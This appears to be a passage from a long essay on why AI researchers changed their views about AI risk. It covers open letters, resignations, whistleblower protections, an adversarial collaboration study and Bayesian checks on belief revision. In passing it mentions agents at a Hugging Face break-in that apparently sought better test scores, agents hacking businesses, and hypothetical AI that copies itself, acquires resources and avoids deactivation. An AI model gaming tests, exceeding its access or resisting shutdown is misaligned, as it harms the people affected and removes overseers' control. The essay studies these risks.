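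The same institute's pause letter of March 2023 went much further, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands signed it, with Bengio and Russell at the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre, who helped to draft it, remembers the mood in Puerto Rico as friendlier. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he says in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*. The companies carried on, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace.

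Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers write that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Kuran's frightened researchers lack common knowledge, which requires each person to know something and also to know that the others know it. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders hadn't signed.

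In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The launch announcement, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists Bengio and Hinton first among the initial signatories. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names on the first day. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000, including some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

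The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May 2023 statement, which included no specific action for them to take. They did not sign either of the two that called for some AI development to stop.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. thezvi gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "deliberately pacing" such work, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

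In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures that day. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki are at the top, with Amodei a few lines below. The site seems to have listed senior people first, so the order doesn't show who signed first. The copy has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324.

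### What a signature shows

One signatory, the Google engineer Jeff Klingner, explains the letter almost as Kuran would. He writes that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories see that the others also think AI development needs to slow down. Employees of Google and OpenAI used the same reasoning earlier in 2026 in a letter on military AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies and argued that the tactic works only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

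But Klingner goes further than the text he signed. Other signatories' comments vary widely, so readers can't infer a person's risk estimate from a signature on this letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in a "deadly race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thinks an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the present pace is dangerous yet, and signed so that people could slow down later if they had to.

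That vagueness was needed to get so many signatures. Nate Soares complains that the opening words, which say a better future is "not guaranteed", are a mild way to describe experts who disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. thezvi shares some of his regret but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because important signatories would have rejected stronger wording. The word "extinction", which company heads had accepted in 2023, doesn't appear.

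Most employees didn't sign the letter. thezvi reprints an estimate that 9.8% signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on LinkedIn staff numbers that may be rough. The other 96% may disagree with the letter, be afraid to sign, or never have seen it. Of the first 1,134 signatures, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous. That suggests some remaining fear, though anonymous signers may have worried more about strangers online than about their managers.

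### Hinton's departure and OpenAI's exit agreements

Employers have more definite ways than colleagues to penalise researchers for speaking. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is the best-known case of someone leaving in order to speak, though he told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75. He also told Zhao that he timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May. He hadn't signed the pause letter that March, and he told the newspaper that he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly.

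Leaving Google can't explain much of Geoffrey Hinton's change of view. In March, while still an employee, he had already given CBS his shorter timeline and hadn't ruled out extinction. Retirement made him more outspoken and brought his warning press coverage, but his new view of digital networks came from his research.

OpenAI had more power over the people who left it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about shares and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's. The company then released most former employees from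 the promise not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

An agreement that stops departing employees from saying why they left can distort the public record for years. If people who leave over safety can't say so, outsiders hear only about family reasons or new projects, and the next employee with doubts has no example to follow.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its four demands, which AI for Less Suffering lists, were that companies should:

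- make no agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, which employees can verify is anonymous;
- allow current and former staff to criticise them to regulators and the public;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist and hundreds of his colleagues signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name. This may not mean that speaking out has become much less risky, because the first letter criticised the signatories' employers, while signatories of the second were asking the government for something their employers also wanted.

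### Four departures in 2026

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he explains that his campaign inside the company began in January, when he objected to Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security after the department's officers had killed at least two people. The campaign grew into an attempt to prevent a deal with the Pentagon. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee their use. Policy staff did not deal with the proposal before Google signed a contract that, Turner says, has no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance by AI.

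He had criticised the deal on X while still an employee, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. He had also published his doubts about the case for AI risk in 2024, while he worked at Google. He was willing to embarrass his employer and disagree with his field, so fear of Google is a poor explanation for why he gave no high estimate of the risk before September 2026. He may not have formed one until later, or nobody may have asked him for one.

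Coxon quit because of the race to superintelligence. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his argument more carefully than most reports. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure, rather than fake, because researchers who see the hazards keep working for fear that a competitor will move faster if they stop. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that it would.

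Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Fortune (2026) also reports that he admitted the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He is still in that role, so he evidently didn't have to resign to say this.

Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team about three weeks earlier. He wrote on X that there was a "terrifying chance" of AI causing immense harm within five years, though he couldn't give an exact probability. According to The Indian Express (2026), he had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, where he would study how misalignment arises in training and whether the field is on track to prevent it.

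His former colleague Bilal Chughtai announced his own resignation two days later. DNA India (2026) reports that he was worried by how fast AI had improved since he entered the field in 2022, by the break-in at Hugging Face, and by how little researchers know about making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He planned to help more people work on the problem.

The dates fit Kuran's account quite well. Engels made his decision before Coxon's post but announced it four days after. Chughtai wrote "I too am extremely concerned" and used Coxon's phrase "earnestly believe". The post probably affected when Engels and Chughtai spoke, and perhaps how strongly, more than what they thought. All three had already spoken publicly in July, when they signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names while employed.

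### What whistleblower laws protect

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and this gap in protection was one reason for the 2024 open letter.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which the law defines as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act, but the law doesn't protect a post on X. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must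 also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further in one respect, because it can protect someone who speaks to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. The protection was due to extend to breaches of the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It still requires a breach of EU law, or reasonable grounds to believe there is one.

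US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report AI-related dangers to public safety, even where no law has been broken, and employers couldn't make them waive this protection. Congress hadn't passed the bill by the end of 2025.

These laws would have done little for the four who left in 2026. Turner objected to a contract that was apparently lawful, and the other three objected to the direction of a whole industry. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), the journalist Ian Krietzberg points out that Coxon revealed no non-public information and so wasn't blowing the whistle on anyone. Forlini wanted documents and specific examples that a regulator could act on. She also thought Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak, because they wouldn't feel they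 had to prove a case first.

### Attention, money and the charge of regulatory capture

There are also rewards for raising the alarm. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and he gave a series of interviews. Warnings have also attracted money since 2015, when Elon Musk promised $10 million for safety research four days after the letter came out, according to Stop Killer Robots. Transformer reports that one training programme for safety researchers has received about 20 times as many applications as it did three years earlier. Kuran's mechanism can work in this direction too. A young researcher at a safety organisation who privately thinks the risk is only one in a thousand may have good reason not to say so.

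When the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. He thought Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark were helping them by frightening politicians, and that the result would be a ban on freely available models and control of AI by a few companies.

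Regulation can favour large companies because fixed costs take up a smaller share of their revenue. If a licence costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million pays half. Even some people who sign the open letters worry about this. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support for "Pacing the Frontier" conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture.

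The companies' conduct supports the charge less well. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured licensing, but in 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill that Bengio backed. If OpenAI had wanted such rules to keep out small rivals, it should have welcomed the bill, though its opposition also reflects poorly on Altman's sincerity. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which is the opposite of what those companies would want if they were trying to burden start-ups. LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from restrictions on doing so. By July 2026, after LeCun had left, Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the employees' letter.

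Even a successful capture wouldn't show that the people who gave the warnings were insincere. LeCun's complaint about Hinton and Bengio was mainly about the effect of what they said. The best evidence of sincerity is that the speaker gave something up to make the statement. Suppose that 5% of researchers who are frightened would resign and give up their shares to say so, but only 0.5% of those who mainly want attention would do the same. Such a resignation would have a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of real fear.

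How much people risked or gave up varied a good deal. Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned. Turner had no job to go to and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, so he no longer gains if its share price rises, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. Engels gave up whatever OpenAI and Anthropic would have paid him, although he had a new job in the field. Hinton gave up little by retiring when he had planned to. Amodei risked almost nothing by signing the July letter, which his company endorsed.

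A sacrifice is evidence that someone believes what they say, but not that they are right. The people who resign are also an unrepresentative sample. Among thousands of employees with a wide range of opinions, the most frightened are the most likely to leave and explain why, while those who think the danger is small have no reason to announce that they are staying.

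## What moved people and what did not: the cases compared

Five things could plausibly change a researcher's mind about AI risk: a surprising capability, an argument, an incident, the failure of their own research, and a colleague's change of mind. The table sorts people by the reason they gave, which may not be the whole explanation. It includes LeCun and Ng for comparison.

| Person | Date | Change of view | Reason given | Trigger |
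|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Early 2023; 2026 | Sooner and more dangerous; sooner again | ChatGPT and GPT-4; Hugging Face break-in | Capability; incident |
| Douglas Hofstadter | By June 2023 | Sooner and more dangerous | Abilities of language models | Capability |
| Matthew Barnett | 2023 | Alignment partly easier | GPT-4's grasp of values | Capability |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Sooner | Faster trend, Claude Opus 4.6 | Capability |
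| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Sooner | Faster trend | Capability |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | More confident of 2028 | Scientific results obtained with AI | Capability |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Early 2023 | Sooner and more dangerous | Brain-like methods fell behind; abilities of language models | Own research; capability |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2000–03; 2020–22 | More dangerous; almost hopeless | Intelligence doesn't determine goals; fast progress and MIRI's failed programme | Argument; capability and own research |
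| Bill Joy | 1998–2000 | More dangerous | Conversation with Ray Kurzweil; faster chips ahead | Argument |
| Stuart Russell | By 2013 | More dangerous | Written objectives are incomplete | Argument |
| Judea Pearl | 2019 | More dangerous | Russell's book | Argument |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | Sooner | AI needs to do less; cheaper training | Argument |
| Alex Turner | 2024; 2026 | Less dangerous; more dangerous | Flaws in the arguments; agents hacking businesses | Argument; incident |
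| Gary Marcus | July 2025 | More dangerous | Grok's output and Elon Musk's remarks | Incident |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | More dangerous in the near term | Automated AI research; recent incidents | Incident |
| I. J. Good | By 1998 | More dangerous | International competition | None of the five |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2012–16 | More dangerous | Experts hadn't studied the question | None of the five |
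| Yann LeCun | None | None | Progress was no surprise | None |
| Andrew Ng | None | None | No believable path to extinction | None |

Of the 17 people who changed their views, eight cited an AI capability as a reason, six an argument, four an incident and two the failure of their own research. Some cited more than one reason, and none cited a colleague's change of mind.

Most people who said an argument changed their view had worked it out largely for themselves while rethinking a subject they knew well. Only Joy and Pearl mainly credited someone else, and Kurzweil hadn't been trying to frighten Joy, because he was enthusiastic about the future that alarmed Joy. People also reacted differently to new AI capabilities. GPT-4 made Bengio more worried because human-level AI seemed closer, and made Barnett less worried because the model understood what people value.

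### Why 2023 and not 2020?

Hinton, Bengio, Hofstadter and Barnett all changed their public positions in 2023, after ChatGPT or GPT-4, but some of the evidence was three years old. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements showing that language models improve steadily with scale, and GPT-3 followed a few months later. Bengio concluded this from GPT-4, but he could have concluded much the same by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2.

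Perhaps the earlier evidence was weaker. GPT-3 scored only half as well as GPT-4 on a test of 57 subjects. Suppose a researcher in 2019 gives a 10% chance that enlarging current systems will lead to human-level AI within 20 years. If GPT-3's results are twice as probable when that is true as when it is false, she moves to 18%, and hardly anyone notices. If GPT-4's results are four times as probable, she then moves to 47% and talks to a newspaper. She seems to have changed her mind suddenly in 2023, although she responded sensibly both times.

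But some people responded earlier. GPT-3 contributed to Yudkowsky's loss of hope, and Cotra published her shorter timeline in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Both were already working on the question, so they knew what such a result would mean for it. Hinton and Bengio were busy with other research, so inattention probably explains part of their delay.

The social risk of speaking out explains less of these changes of view. Hofstadter kept his fear out of his articles for years, but Hinton had shared his doubts with a reporter in 2015, and Bengio doesn't describe hiding any. The strength of the evidence in 2023 matters most for Hinton and Bengio, because it persuaded people who had paid little attention to weaker signs.

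### Eight weeks of argument

While Hinton was preparing to leave Google, the Forecasting Research Institute was testing whether people who disagree about AI risk can persuade each other. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

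In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and critics suspected that the groups hadn't argued for long enough. For the new study, the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

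For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, debated on a private forum and met opponents on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

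The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited something like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the group's average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

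When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the list each side wrote for its opponents mostly matched the opponents' own, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the other side left out one argument, made by a concerned participant, that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The omission matters because each side multiplies probabilities in its own favour. If survival depends on five independent conditions that each have a 90% chance, the chance of disaster is 41%.

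Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described a change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

Another reader of the institute's summary argued that if the case for AI risk can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, it is probably weak. The reader added that superforecasters would lose little by admitting an error, whereas safety researchers, if right, are among the most important people in history. This is a reasonable argument for giving the sceptics' view some weight. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

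### What would have changed their minds

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 events that might change people's estimates. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about the risk if it happened. An event is informative if it has a fair chance of happening and would change people's estimates a lot.

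Sceptics whose beliefs are consistent can't think it likely that they will later see AI as much riskier, because their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

For both groups, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds:

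- The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. They thought this had a 5% chance of happening, and it would raise their own median estimate of catastrophe to 1%.
- The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say that their estimates had halved. They gave this a 20% chance, and it would lower their median to 6%. It would not change the median sceptic's estimate at all.

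Nobody in the table of triggers named a colleague's change of mind, yet these participants expected it to affect them more than almost anything else. Both could be accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would take their peers' change of mind mainly as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Someone who followed her colleagues after a new AI model came out would probably name the model as her reason.

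Progress in AI's abilities, the most common trigger in the table, would have made little difference to the sceptics. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk barely depended on whether AI solved new mathematical problems, and stayed the same whether or not AI reached the study's programming milestone. This is because both groups already expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Bengio had been calm largely because he thought human-level AI was far away, and ChatGPT removed that reason. The sceptics were calm for other reasons, chiefly that they thought killing everyone would be hard and that people would respond to warning signs.

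The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would raise their estimates of the risk. If METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance by 2030. On average, learning whether it had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

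Another question was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face nearly fits, though a referee would have to decide whether agents trying to get a better test score were seeking power. Even if the answer to the question were clearly yes, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate only to 0.2%.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

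### Does it matter whether experts know the arguments?

Field thought unfamiliarity might explain much of the calm among AI experts, and his 2025 survey measured it directly. He asked 111 people how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the phrase. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (His abstract wrongly gives that as the share who had heard of it at all.)

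Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But specialists often don't know each other's vocabulary. In the same survey, 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, since about half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop the drives that instrumental convergence describes.

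The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether people are unworried because they don't know the arguments. The sceptics who took part received the arguments and showed they could repeat them, but stayed sceptical, so ignorance can't explain their views. It may still explain the views of many experts who have never looked into the subject.

The short texts in Field's experiment were by Russell, Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a *Wired* news article for comparison. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but even that text hardly changed their views.

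### Newcomers and experts

A live audience was easier to move. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

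They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The answers were ranges, such as 40–60%. Afterwards 33% chose a higher range, 7% chose a lower one and 61% didn't move (the figures are rounded). The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who had known least moved most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift, in percentage points |
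|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row describes only two people who changed their answers. If each answer had been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down a quarter of the time. The result is therefore no real evidence that experts become less worried when they hear the argument.

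The shift among newcomers is too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who have just listened to a warning may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have judged that they had known little before, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are. The audience was also unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was around 50%, whereas the median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey.

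Even so, argument probably does move newcomers more than people who know the subject. The reason is probably that an argument should change someone's estimate only once. An expert who took it into account years ago has no reason to move when she hears it again, so she isn't necessarily being stubborn. The amount of time can't explain the difference, because about an hour at Harvard moved people more than 80 hours moved the sceptics.

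The individual cases fit this only partly. Arguments changed the minds of Turner and Cotra when they were already experts on the subject, though the arguments were partly new to them. Pearl and Bengio were experts in AI but not in AI safety, and when they read Russell's book, only Pearl changed his mind straight away. The comparison is also biased, since most of the people in the first table are there because they changed their minds, and most of the Harvard audience didn't.

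Bengio's case also shows that a study can miss an argument's effect if it ends too soon. A survey taken the week after he finished the book would probably have recorded no change, even though the book affected how he reacted to ChatGPT more than three years later. Neither Field's experiment nor the Harvard survey followed people beyond a single session, and the adversarial collaboration lasted two months, so none could have detected an effect that took years to appear.

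## Were the changes well calibrated?

A researcher can change her mind for a good reason and still change it too much or too little. The usual check is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance, about two should happen. Hinton, Bengio and most of the others have given probabilities for only a few events, nearly all still in the future. But some shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and even before an outcome is known, it is also possible to test whether a series of revisions makes sense.

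### What can be scored

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, and survival is only weak evidence that a forecast was too high. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the sceptic had given that outcome a 99.9% chance and the pessimist 90%, so the Bayes factor in the sceptic's favour is only 1.1. Someone who started with even odds on which of them was right should then be about 53% confident in the sceptic. If the pessimist had instead given Alex Turner's figure of one in three, that confidence would still rise only to 60%.

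Forecasts with dates are easier to score. Hinton's forecast of an AI "Chernobyl" runs to the end of 2027, and LeCun's bet against language models ends in June 2028. But one forecast can't establish anyone's calibration. Shane Legg has long given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so he could be perfectly calibrated even if it doesn't arrive by then. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

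Predictions of test scores, such as those in Jacob Steinhardt's contest and the wager on the Mathematical Olympiad, can be checked much sooner. They show how well people judge the speed of progress, but not how well they judge the danger.

The pattern of a person's revisions can be tested without knowing the outcome, because probabilities held at different times have to be consistent with one another. A person who passes the test may still be wrong about AI.

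### How much evidence a change needs

Raising the probability of disaster from 1% to 20% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:4, which takes a Bayes factor of about 25. The new evidence must be about 25 times as probable if disaster is coming as if it isn't. One observation is rarely that strong, but two independent ones with a factor of 5 each would be enough. A rise from 40% to 59% is also 19 points but needs a factor of only about 2.2, so changes of the same number of points can require very different amounts of evidence.

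A large rise should also have seemed unlikely beforehand. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote the 2023 report on scheming, explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that nobody should give more than a one-in-x chance that their own probability will later grow x times. Someone at 1% should therefore give at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20%. The limit that applied to the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration is a case of the same rule.

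The rule is demanding for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the risk at one in five million, so he should have given at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise his estimate above 0.2%. Carlsmith imagines such a sceptic who sees a very impressive new model and begins to feel that the risk is perhaps 1%, which is 50,000 times higher. If the model's ability caused the rise, the sceptic should have thought beforehand that such a model was almost impossible, and few sceptics would say that they did.

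Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule to numbers nobody has thought about. He imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next US president will be a potato. The person says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. They have multiplied the figure by ten billion without new evidence, but this shows only that they had no real estimate. The same may be true of some figures that researchers gave because an interviewer insisted.

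### Changes people can see coming

A researcher's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is 95% sure that next year she will put the risk of disaster at 20%, she should put it at at least 19% now, because 0.95 × 20% is 19% and the remaining 5% of cases can only add to that. If she tells people 5% but privately expects the next generation of models to frighten her into saying 20%, she is leaving that expectation out of her estimate.

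Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently capable AI agents would exist by then at 65%. These estimates imply a risk of just under 8% if such agents did exist. When he tried to imagine facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be far more frightened than that figure implied. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He accepts that new evidence may have justified the increase, but he leans towards the simpler explanation that the old number was wrong.

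He compares his earlier self to a young man who signs up for a war knowing that some of his friends will die, and is still shocked when they do. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but new ones still surprised him. But a stronger feeling isn't always a better guide. Someone afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once the plane door closes, but has no reason to adopt that higher estimate beforehand.

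A sensible person can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of view. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, the lead author of the large surveys of AI researchers. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downriver that says so. He is 80% sure that he won't see the sign and that his estimate will rise to 10%. There is a 20% chance that he will see it and that his estimate will drop to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 8%, which is his current estimate.

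Someone who thinks AGI will probably come, and that it carries a small risk if it does, is in the same position and should expect to become a little more worried each year that AI keeps improving. But the boatman's estimate rises by only two points. If he passes the place where the sign would be and suddenly puts his chance of dying at 50%, the missing sign can't be the whole explanation.

The people who grew more worried after GPT-4 may therefore have reasoned well, even if they could have predicted which way their views would move. A large increase in worry is harder to defend if they had fully expected a model that good.

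### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), gives a way to test a whole series of revisions. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People should change their minds because they are learning something, so someone who keeps doing so should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

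Their example is someone watching two tosses of a fair coin and estimating the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she rises to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

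Suppose a researcher puts the risk of disaster at 10%, then 30%, then 15%, then 40%. The movement is 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.25², or 0.125. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.24, so the fall in uncertainty is −0.15.

A perfectly rational researcher could show this mismatch after a run of surprising evidence, because the two quantities have to match only on average. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for someone who starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer, total movement would have to exceed 1.64 before one series justified rejecting rational updating at the usual 5% level. If the disaster happened, the researcher's last step from 40% to 100% would bring her total to only 0.485. For their main statistical test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a combined movement of at least 3. A complete series that starts at 10% has an expected movement of 0.09, so reaching 3 would take about 33 such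 series.

With enough series, the test detects overreaction. Suppose someone starts at 20% and receives a report that is right 80% of the time. They should move to 50% if the report is positive and to about 6% if it is negative. Weighted by their probabilities, those results average 20%. Someone who counts the report twice moves to 80% or 1.5% instead. The weighted average is then nearly 27%, so their estimate tends to drift upwards for no good reason.

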